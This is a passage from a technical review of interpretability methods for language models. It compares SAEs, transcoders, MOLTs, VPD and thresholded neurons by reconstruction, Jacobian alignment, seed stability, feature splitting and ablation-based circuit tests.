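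Jacobian alignment tests how the replacement responds to small changes in its input, which the other two measures do not. But alignment is a cosine similarity, which ignores size, so a replacement whose output is always half the correct size still has an alignment of 1. Alignment can also miss a skipped step when the replacement covers more than one layer. For example, the four latents that reproduce the Boolean network in a single step match its output everywhere between −1 and 1, so their derivatives match there too.

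### What L0 counts

All three scores usually improve as more units become active, so researchers compare methods at the same L0. This is reasonable for two SAEs of the same kind, but units of different methods differ greatly in size. In a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, one active unit would contain the following:

| Unit | What it contains | Numbers stored |
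|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latent | One encoder direction and one decoder direction | 1,536 |
| CLT latent in the first of four layers | One encoder direction and four decoder directions | 3,840 |
| VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix | One direction in the stream and one across the neurons | 3,840 |
| MOLT transform of rank 512 | A gate, 512 input directions and 512 output directions | 787,200 |

The units also cover different amounts of computation. One transcoder latent spans an MLP layer from input to output, while VPD needs at least one subcomponent in each of the layer's two matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore compares methods by active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output, and total parameters in active units. None of these counts measures how hard a unit is to understand.

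### SAEs against transcoders

Published comparisons do not consistently show that transcoders match a layer's output less well than SAEs do, although a transcoder has to predict that output without receiving it as input.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, varying the sparsity penalty separately for each method. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. But *Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied Google's public release of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, reports that transcoders for Gemma 2 2B raised the model's loss more than SAEs did at the same L0.

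*Gemma Scope* lists several possible reasons for the disagreement. Unlike GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 has gated MLP layers, which may be harder to imitate. JumpReLU and other details of the training recipe may also help SAEs more than transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own comparison, since a team may tune its own method more carefully than the alternative.

Paulo and colleagues used one training recipe for all methods, and their results suggest that the skip connection matters more than the choice between SAEs and plain transcoders. They measured how much the model's loss rose, in percent, with each replacement in place:

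| Model | Active latents | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160m | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410m | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did best in every row, including on the model where *Gemma Scope* had found plain transcoders worse than SAEs. Plain transcoders did worse than SAEs in both rows that include them. They also got worse when the number of active latents doubled, an odd result that suggests training was not entirely reliable.

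Part of this advantage comes from the skip matrix, which L0 does not count. In Gemma 2 2B, the matrix has about 5.3 million parameters, 36 times as many as the 32 active latents combined.

More recently, *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) compared transcoders with SAEs on FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns random noise into a picture in a few steps. In the part of the model studied, image and text tokens go through separate MLP layers. The researchers trained three transcoders and three SAEs for each kind of token in each of three blocks, one early, one middle and one late. The two methods had identical architectures and differed only in that transcoders read the layer's input while SAEs read its output. In all six combinations of block and token type, transcoders matched SAEs or did modestly better at the same L0.

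This is the cleanest of these comparisons because so little differs between the two methods, but it measures only reconstruction error, which can rank methods differently from replacement loss. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that researchers came to prefer transcoders partly because they disturb predictions less than SAEs with similar reconstruction error. Thresholded versions of the model's own neurons have the same advantage over transcoders. Mazur and colleagues also had to give their transcoders the current denoising step as an extra input. Without it, the transcoders for text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents. The MLP layer itself receives this information only through its normal input.

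These results do not support a general ranking, but they suggest that transcoders can be competitive with SAEs at the same L0 despite their harder task, so getting simpler links between latents need not greatly reduce accuracy. Transcoders had a clearer advantage on the layer with known sparse neurons that Korznikov and colleagues built, but that layer had the same form as a transcoder.

Differences in path length can also affect comparisons among transcoders. Shi and colleagues report a score from the circuit-tracing work of Ameisen and colleagues, the share of influence in an attribution graph that does not pass through error nodes. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million latents scored 0.61, while per-layer transcoders of the same total size scored 0.37. But paths in the CLT's graphs averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, so they had fewer chances to meet an error node. If every step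 kept the same share of the influence, that share would be about 81% for the CLT and 76% for the per-layer transcoders. By this rough calculation, most of the gap in scores comes from path length. The shorter paths are an improvement if the CLT merged repeated steps, but not if it skipped real ones.

### What sparse links cost in reconstruction

Making a JSAE's links sparse worsens its reconstruction only slightly if the penalty $\lambda$ is well chosen. Farnik and colleagues found a compromise between sparsity and reconstruction at $\lambda = 0.5$ in Pythia-410m and at around 1 in Pythia-70m. In Pythia-160m, all the quality measures worsened when $\lambda$ exceeded 1, including how much the SAEs raised the model's loss.

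These compromises may look better than they are, because Farnik and colleagues plotted a loss score averaged over both SAEs, and almost all the damage is in the output SAE. If the output SAE's score fell by ten points and the input SAE's stayed the same, the average would fall by only five.

The swap also tests only the two dictionaries. Researchers put each SAE's reconstruction into the model, but the model's own MLP layer still computes what happens between them, so a good score doesn't show that the few strong links are enough. To test the links, researchers need to remove the weak ones and measure the effect. Fillingham and colleagues did this and found only a modest overall advantage for JSAEs.

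Farnik and colleagues don't think there is yet a meaningful way to compare JSAEs and transcoders numerically, because the two methods make different things sparse. One could compare their replacement losses, but the same L0 would mean something different for each method.

### MOLTs against transcoders

Mixtures of linear transforms (MOLTs) have the largest reported advantage over transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders of several sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, matching the total number of parameters at each size. Even the smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error at a given L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute.

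Each fourfold increase in compute doubled the number of parameters and training steps, so 1,024 times the compute means 32 times as many of each. The largest transcoders had about 10 million latents. By these proportions, the smallest MOLTs had some 4,000 transforms and roughly as many parameters in total as a transcoder with 300,000 latents. Unlike the MOLTs' results, the transcoders' results seemed to level off at the largest sizes, though Lindsey and colleagues say that poor tuning might explain this.

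Much of the MOLT's advantage probably comes from counting each transform as one unit. The transforms in the mixture have an average rank of about 83, so at the same L0 a MOLT applies at least 80 times as many parameters to each token as a transcoder does. A transcoder with 80 times as many active latents would also reconstruct the layer better, but it would be much harder to interpret. The result therefore shows that a few large linear maps can approximate this layer much better than the same number of single directions, but not that the MOLT's account of the layer is simpler.

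The Jacobian results are harder to explain by counting active latents alone. In the 18-layer model from the circuit-tracing work, MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders at the same L0. The transcoders' alignment fell as they grew, while the MOLTs' alignment was more stable. The limit on a transcoder's rank helps explain why its alignment is lower, but not why it falls with size, because the limit depends on the number of active latents, not dictionary size. Alignment may fall because larger dictionaries contain narrower latents, which can give the right output on familiar inputs but respond wrongly to small changes, as Olah's memorising latent did.

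Whatever the cause, this is a warning against judging transcoders by reconstruction error alone. A larger dictionary normally reduces the error, so a team that tracks only the error could make its transcoders less faithful while believing it had improved them.

The evidence for MOLTs is still preliminary. The error comparison covers one layer of one model, and the alignment comparison comes from a different model. The closest independent support comes from the Mixture of Decoders by Oldfield and colleagues, which also had a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders. But it shares one dense matrix among all its maps, so it is not a replication of MOLTs.

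### How much of a small model VPD reproduces

VPD allows a more demanding test because it decomposes almost the whole model. In the Goodfire team's small model, 205 subcomponents were important per token on average, or eight or nine for each of the 24 matrices. That is about 2% of the 9,972 that were live after training. Of the 205, 92 were in the last layer and 19 in the second.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the model's loss with different sets of subcomponents switched on, always without the remainder $\Delta$:

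| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss as the sparse version. A loss of 2.94 gives 11.8%, so the sparse version predicts text about as well as the original did 11.8% of the way through training.

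The measure makes small differences look large because a model's loss falls quickly at first during training and then very slowly. An increase of 0.01 in the loss lowers the figure from 100% to 82.4%. When the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the model gives the correct token about 79% as much probability as before, on a geometric average. That is a moderate drop in accuracy, but it is also the difference between a language model at the end of training and one at an early stage.

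The rows also test different things. With all subcomponents on, the description isn't sparse, and the test shows only that the remainder is small. Random masks leave unimportant subcomponents at half strength on average, so 26.9% isn't the score of a sparse description either. That score does show that the model still works fairly well when many supposedly unimportant subcomponents are partly removed, although masks chosen to do damage are far more harmful. Only the figures of 8% to 12% apply to explanations with a couple of hundred subcomponents per token.

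The Goodfire team compares its results with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported when their SAE with 16 million latents replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's figures are similar or better, even though it decomposes every layer. But GPT-4 is much larger than the model VPD decomposes, and the team warns that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well. The comparison is not much evidence about how VPD would do on a large model.

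### VPD against transcoders

The team also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers of its small model at once. VPD raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, under all three ways of counting it. However, the test favours VPD because it measures the model's final predictions, which VPD is trained to preserve and transcoders normally are not.

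When the team also trained the transcoders to preserve the final predictions, VPD's lead disappeared. The results then depended on what each transcoder read. In one set-up, it reads the residual stream with the errors from all earlier replacements. In a second, it reads the clean stream from the original model. In a third, the team replaces only one layer at a time. A replacement that computes what the original layer computes should do about equally well in all three.

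The transcoders did well only on the kind of input they were trained on. Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by as little as 0.18 on clean inputs, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 on a stream with errors. Those trained on a stream with errors raised it by as little as 0.32 there, but by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs, because they had learned to correct the errors of earlier transcoders, which the original layers never have to do. This is direct evidence that a low replacement loss can come from the wrong computation. Training each transcoder alone made it more robust. Using one at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19, but using all four together still raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

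VPD's loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 in every set-up. The best transcoders did better under the conditions they were trained for, which the team regards as an expected trade-off for VPD's faithfulness. VPD's remaining advantage is its stability across set-ups, which arguably matters more than a slightly lower loss to someone who wants to know what the original layers do.

The stability is not purely a sign of faithfulness, though. VPD is trained with random parts of random matrices removed, so its training included conditions like those in all three tests, whereas each transcoder was trained under only one. Its importance network also receives the original model's activations, so errors in earlier layers need not affect which subcomponents are selected, whereas a transcoder's latents are selected from the stream it receives, even if that stream is distorted. A fairer test would be to train transcoders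 on a mixture of all three set-ups and check whether the gap remains.

Training on the final predictions may also become less practical as models grow. When Cao and colleagues applied VPD to single matrices in larger models, adding a loss for reconstructing the matrix's own output made the subcomponents more interpretable and more distinct, though their own method still did better. A local loss makes it harder for one part to compensate for another's errors, but like other reconstruction losses, it rewards matching the parts of the output that vary most, whether or not the model uses them.

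## Comparison with the model's own neurons and between training runs

Replacement tests measure how accurate an approximation is, but not whether it gives researchers anything they didn't already have. If a transcoder's latents mostly copy the MLP layer's own neurons, researchers could study the neurons directly and avoid the reconstruction error. Researchers can also train the transcoder a second time from different random starting values. If it ends up with different latents, some of them probably reflect the starting values rather than the model.

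Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because neurons are polysemantic. Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was necessary by treating a layer's neurons as the latents of an SAE and ignoring their weak activations. These thresholded neurons matched learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski published in October 2026, extends the comparison to transcoders. (Shabalin also co-wrote the paper by Paulo and colleagues that argued for transcoders over SAEs.)

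### Neurons as a baseline

A fair comparison takes some preparation, because recent models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron reads two directions of the input $x$. The activation of neuron $i$ is

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x.$$

When $g_i$ is large, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so the activation is roughly $g_i u_i$. Its gradient is then roughly $g_i w^{\text{up}}_i + u_i w^{\text{gate}}_i$, a weighted sum of the neuron's two input directions. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are about the same size, the gradient points along $w^{\text{up}}_i + w^{\text{gate}}_i$ when $u_i$ is positive and along $w^{\text{up}}_i - w^{\text{gate}}_i$ when it is negative. A strongly active neuron therefore behaves like one of two latents, which have different encoder directions and opposite decoder directions. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons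 per layer, which gives 20,480 latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep only the $k$ most active latents on each token, with $k$ usually between 32 and 128.

Unmodified, these neurons replace the layer poorly. On Gemma 3 4B their reconstruction error is above 1, worse than always outputting the average, probably because this model normalises each MLP layer's output. Applying one trained linear map to the neurons' combined output largely solves the problem. The model's predictions then stay closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the reconstruction error is still higher. A skip connection narrows the gap in reconstruction error without improving the predictions. The same pattern appears in other models, so some of what transcoders learn seems to improve reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

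The linear map has about 6.6 million entries, but it obscures less of the computation than a skip matrix does, because one can multiply it into the neurons' output weights and each neuron still writes a single fixed direction. A bigger concern is that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the map partly to preserve the model's predictions, while transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct the layer's output. The choice between these two objectives determined the outcome of the comparison between VPD and transcoders, and it may account for part of the neurons' advantage here. Fitting the same kind of map to the transcoders' outputs would be a fairer test.

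### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the latents of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the layers they replace. The transcoders were for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each latent, they found the neuron with the most similar weights. In most of the transcoders, the latents formed two groups. One was a tight cluster in which each latent matched a single neuron in both encoder and decoder direction. They call a latent a neuron feature (here, a neuron-like latent) if both cosine similarities exceed a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Chance can't explain these matches, because the closest of 20,480 random directions in this space would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08.

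These are some of the results two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Model | Latents per layer | Neuron-like share of latents | Neuron-like share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |
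| Llama 3.2 1B (CLT) | 32,000 | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron-like latents fire on average more than ten times as often as the others, so a small share of the latents can supply most of the activations. The share of activations that comes from neuron-like latents depends on the threshold and the layer. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, it ranges from 14% to 59% and is close to half in most of the transcoders. It is usually lower in the first half. The share rises with model size in the Gemma family because larger models have more neurons to copy while the dictionary stays the same size, so the rise doesn't mean that larger models are easier to read neuron by neuron.

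The strength of a neuron's activation is also a very good predictor of when its latent copy fires, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977. But the latent fires only about a third as often as the neuron, so it tends to respond only to the neuron's strong activations.

Training can fail to find neurons even when they are the right answer, so a neuron without a copy may still be a good unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new MLP layers to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. A new layer of the same form and width recovered 72.6% of the original neurons at a threshold of 0.7, and one of half the width recovered 28.2%. Korznikov and colleagues' transcoder also missed many of the known neurons in a layer that it could have copied exactly.

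All 13 transcoders are for dense base models, in which every neuron runs on every token, and most of the text was English. Many current models use mixtures of experts instead. One such layer in Qwen 3.5 has 131,584 neurons, or about 263,000 units if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. A typical transcoder for a model of that size has about 262,000 latents, nearly the same number, so it could add little beyond the neurons themselves. In a first attempt to train one, the transcoder copied only a quarter of the neurons.

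### Which latents match the layer's Jacobian

A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active latent, so researchers can compute it separately for any group of latents. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had a Jacobian alignment of about 0.3 with the original layer. The neuron-like latents alone had the same alignment, while all the others together had about 0.05.

The result for neuron-like latents partly follows from their definition. Each latent's term has rank one, and the cosine similarity between two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output directions:

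$$\cos\!\left(d\,e^{\top},\; w^{\text{out}} (w^{\text{in}})^{\top}\right) = \cos(d, w^{\text{out}})\,\cos(e, w^{\text{in}}).$$

A latent that matches a neuron at 0.7 on both sides therefore has a similarity of 0.49 to that neuron's own term in the layer's Jacobian. The other latents' score of 0.05 is more informative, because the definition doesn't require it to be so low. If those latents captured real features that the layer spreads over many neurons, Olah's account suggests that the features would have large singular values in the Jacobian, so the latents should score higher than 0.05.

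The limit on a transcoder's rank doesn't explain its low alignment either. The same number of thresholded neurons has the same limit, yet in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models the neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

However, a Jacobian covers only small changes. A latent could mispredict the effects of those changes and still correctly predict what happens when a feature appears or disappears altogether. Shabalin and Piotrowski list this as a limitation of their study, which did not test faithfulness under larger interventions.

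They also looked briefly at two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across layers and models. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, which would fit the skipped steps that Lange and colleagues found. But a neuron writes only at its own layer, so a latent that correctly merged a step repeated over ten layers would also look unlike any single neuron. The correlation therefore can't show whether a latent merged steps correctly or skipped them.

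### What transcoders separate and neurons mix

If late latents are mostly copies, the case for transcoders depends on their finding concepts that no single neuron represents. A common way to look for such concepts is sparse probing, which scores the single unit that best detects each one. On a standard set of 113 tasks, including sentiment, code and toxicity, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons did better than transcoder latents in all eight models tested, with an average lead of 0.01 to 0.07 AUROC.

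Transcoders scored higher than neurons on tasks about word pairs, so the researchers built a larger test from 1,500 common pairs such as "social security". The other examples in each task contained only one of the two words. Transcoders scored higher again, but neurons reached an average AUROC of 0.988, which suggests that they detect word pairs almost perfectly.

However, the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the target pair in 75.6% of cases for the Gemma 3 4B transcoder and almost never for neurons. This difference is strong evidence that transcoders isolate some things that neurons mix. It is also a reason for caution about probing scores, including those on which neurons did better, because a neuron can respond more to "social security" than to either word alone and still respond most to something unrelated.

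How well a transcoder isolates word pairs depends on how it was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder matched the pair in 2.6% of cases. A version also trained to reconstruct the output from smaller portions of the dictionary alone matched it in 21.7%. These tests used only the first six layers, where neuron-like latents are less common, so they don't contradict the finding that latents in late layers are often copies of neurons.

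Researchers often look only at a neuron's top examples, which makes the neuron seem more consistent than it is. Readability scores show this effect. In the test, a language model saw ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit a new passage belonged to. When the passages came from each unit's strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents. When they came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the latents' did.

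The colour red gives a concrete case. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and examined layer 22. Three neurons responded, and none was specific to red. One also fires on "transparent", another fires on colours in general, and the third fires on similar-sounding pieces of words such as "ted". One of their TopK transcoders had latents that fired only on "red". The decoder direction of one of these was close to a weighted sum of four neurons, mainly the first two:

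$$d_{\text{red}} \approx 0.68\,n_{\text{red/transparent}} + 0.38\,n_{\text{colour}} + \text{two smaller terms}.$$

This sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the latent, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. It plausibly singles out red, because "transparent" activates only the first of the two neurons and "blue" only the second. But on the same prompt, the public Gemma transcoder only copied the three neurons, including their failure to distinguish red from transparent. Whether a transcoder separates the two meanings depends on the training run, and the researchers are unsure whether the model itself treats red as a separate feature.

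### Copies in known mechanisms

Neuron-like latents also appear in mechanisms that other researchers have studied in detail. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Their activations repeat as the numbers increase, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Setting all 28 neurons to zero cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that write to the same part of the residual stream. They examined three transcoders and found the most, 87, in a public one with 131,000 latents. Of these, 63 closely matched the output direction of one of the 28 neurons. On a grid of additions from 1 + 1 to 99 + 99, the activations of these 63 latents had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their matching neurons. The transcoder largely kept the model's periodic units, despite the worry that sparsity pressure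 makes transcoders turn arithmetic into a lookup table. But the model studied was not Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the result doesn't show whether the lookup table found in Haiku is real.

Subtracting the contributions of all 87 latents from the layer's output cut accuracy to 30.6%. Subtracting only the 63 neuron-like latents' contributions cut it to 75.2%, and subtracting only the other 24's had no noticeable effect. The researchers conclude that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. The results don't quite support this, because if the 24 contributed nothing, subtracting all 87 should also have left accuracy at about 75%. The 24 seem to carry something that the model needs when the other 63 are removed.

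Another group of latents tracks how far the model is into a line of text, which helps it predict line breaks. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest such latents followed the activity of a single neuron. A looser search across all layers found 142 candidates. Only 27 of them were neuron-like, though many of the 142 had no sharp peak at any position.

### Training again from a different seed

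Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents appeared in both runs. They saw this dependence on the seed in three language models and with several kinds of SAE. It was stronger for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

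Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as recurring if the second run had one with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder direction:

| Latents in the dictionary | Recurring | Neuron-like | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
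| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of recurring latents, so their share fell from about 30% to 2%. About 90% of neuron-like latents recurred at every dictionary size, while only about 1% of the other latents recurred in the largest dictionary. That dictionary had 22,000 recurring latents, not many more than the 20,480 units that the neurons already provide.

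One reason is that many latents hardly move during training. In the TopK runs, the encoder direction of a typical latent that was not neuron-like still had a cosine similarity of 0.48 with its random starting direction, while neuron-like latents had turned almost completely away from theirs. This also makes the test stricter than it looks. Suppose that two runs learn exactly the same direction but each latent keeps a similarity of $c$ with its own starting direction. Since two random directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity between the two latents is only

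$$\left(\sqrt{1-c^2}\right)^2 = 1 - c^2,$$

which falls below 0.7 once $c$ exceeds 0.55. The values of $c$ were spread over almost the whole range, so a large minority of latents would have failed the test even if both runs had learned the same thing.

The results also depend heavily on the activation function. JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 latents had 67,000 recurring latents, only 13,000 of which could be neuron copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the rest. Little besides neuron copies is stable in their TopK transcoders, but this probably isn't true of transcoders in general, since most of the public ones in their survey use JumpReLU.

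VPD does worse than ordinary transcoders on a similar test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the average similarity between each unit and its closest counterpart in a run with a different seed. Per-layer transcoders with about 4,000 latents scored 0.81 and cross-layer ones 0.61. VPD scored 0.48 for the directions its subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. The training objective probably explains part of the gap between VPD and the transcoders, because transcoders trained to preserve the model's final predictions, as VPD is, scored 0.44 and 0.35.

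The Goodfire team is unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. But if another seed would have divided the weights differently, a subcomponent from a single run is one valid way to describe part of the model and not necessarily a mechanism that the model has. Recurrence doesn't prove faithfulness either. A false latent like Olah's memorising one could recur in every run, because the training objective rewards it each time.

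### Whether larger dictionaries split features

Feature splitting raises a related problem because it makes the units depend on the size of the dictionary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports VPD runs with half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents. The number of live subcomponents, which activate at least once per million tokens, stayed about the same, as did sparsity and reconstruction. In transcoders, the number of live latents grew when the dictionary went from 4,000 to 32,000. However, even the smallest VPD run started with about 19,500 subcomponents, nearly twice the roughly 10,000 that the main run used. The test therefore shows that VPD leaves spare capacity unused, but it doesn't show that VPD would find the same parts with too little capacity.

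The team also checked whether the extra transcoder latents were new or were fragments of old ones. They counted a match when two output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the latents in the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the large one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents between the smallest and largest VPD runs. The constant number of live subcomponents is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting than the 2.7% figure, because subcomponents from different runs resemble each other so little that many would not have even one match.

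Shabalin and Piotrowski, by contrast, report that feature splitting does not appear in their transcoders by default. The two teams studied different models, a small one with ordinary MLP layers and a much larger one with gated layers, and also measured different things. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how many latents copy the same neuron. In the public Gemma 3 4B transcoder the median was two, one for each sign of the neuron's activation, so duplicates were rare. Little can be inferred from this about the latents that are not copies, which make up most of the dictionary. The Goodfire test includes all latents but does not account for what activates them. Two latents that promote the same word in unrelated contexts would count as a split, so 57% is probably an overestimate of feature splitting.

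By Goodfire's other measure, Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders behave much like Goodfire's own. As the dictionary grew, the number of live latents rose from 32,000 to 895,000, while the number of recurring latents barely doubled. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's JumpReLU runs, the number of live latents levelled off at about 263,000, so this growth is not inevitable either.

Many of the extra latents may be pieces of neurons. When a latent in the public Gemma transcoder fires, the neuron with the most similar weights is among the 128 most active about 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. Dividing up that neuron is what a transcoder is for if the neuron mixes several features, as with "red", but it is feature splitting if the neuron represents only one. We can't tell these cases apart by counting latents, but we might by changing one piece at a time in the original model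 and comparing the effects.

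## Tests that remove parts of the model

An explanation that names a few important parts of a model implies that the rest are unnecessary. Researchers test this by ablation, which means switching off parts of the model and measuring how its output changes. The results depend heavily on what they replace the parts with and which combinations they remove.

### Ways to switch off a part

Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to zero. This can do more damage than intended because it also removes the part of the activation that is the same on every input. If a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, later layers may work properly only when it is about 10. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over many inputs, here 10, and so removes only the variation.

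Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with its activation on a second prompt that has a different right answer. This finds the parts that distinguish the two prompts, but it misses parts the task needs if they behave the same on both. Gao and colleagues saw this in a task where a model has to track whether a Python variable is a set or a string. The variable had the same name in both prompts of each pair, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token.

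Ablation can also be partial. For example, VPD applies random and adversarial masks to pieces of the weights. These masks don't require a substitute activation.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

A circuit is a small set of parts that together produce a behaviour. One way to find a circuit is to estimate each part's effect on the output from gradients and keep the parts with the largest effects. Another is pruning, which learns what to keep. Gao and colleagues give every node of the model an on-off switch, where a node is a single neuron, attention channel, or point at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They mean-ablate the nodes that are off and minimise

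$$\mathcal{L} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes kept}.$$

An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so training substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. The method then keeps just enough nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86. It found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient did.

Two scores are common for judging the result. Let $m$ measure the behaviour, for instance by how much higher the model scores the right verb than the wrong one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the scores as

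$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

with each term averaged over many prompts. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, $\overline{C}$ is the model with only the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated. (They call the first score faithfulness, but it is a weaker property than mechanistic faithfulness.) A perfect circuit has a sufficiency of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good. If $m$ is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 for the circuit alone and 1.4 without the circuit, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1.

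The second score, completeness, detects redundancy. If a model has two separate circuits that can each do the whole task, each has a sufficiency of 1. But removing only one changes nothing, so its completeness is also 1, which shows that the explanation has left something out.

Each score comes from removing only one combination of parts. Parts with opposite effects can cancel out when researchers remove them together, so a circuit can look sufficient when it isn't. The weaker test that VPD avoids has the same problem. Pruning makes such cancellations likely because it favours whichever removals give the best answer with the fewest parts left, whether or not the removed parts were idle. With 20 parts, there are about a million combinations to choose from.

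### Six subcomponents or 150

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how much the choice of test can matter. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the small model that the Goodfire team decomposed gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The team kept the VPD subcomponents fixed and looked for the smallest set that preserved this one prediction. Six subcomponents were enough when the prediction only had to survive the removal of all the others at once, but the search kept 150 when the prediction also had to survive random and adversarial masks.

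The table gives the probability of "her" when the team treated the remaining subcomponents in different ways:

| Treatment of the remaining subcomponents | Six kept | 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two paths. One starts at "princess", passes through the first MLP layer and reaches "lost" through the last attention layer. It apparently carries the information that the person is female. The other starts at "lost" and passes through the third MLP layer, which raises the scores of pronouns. Both paths also matter in the full model. They match the two strongest paths in the larger graph almost exactly, and removing the last subcomponent of the first path from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The six subcomponents also predict "her" when "lady" replaces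 "princess".

However, the six subcomponents do not include the parts of the model that suppress other predictions. The full model gives "her" a probability of only 0.586 because some of its parts favour other words. The small circuit gives "her" a higher probability because it leaves out both those parts and the ones that suppress them. An adversary can keep the parts that favour other words and remove only the ones that suppress them. The six subcomponents therefore explain what raises the probability of "her", but not how the full model ranks it above the alternatives.

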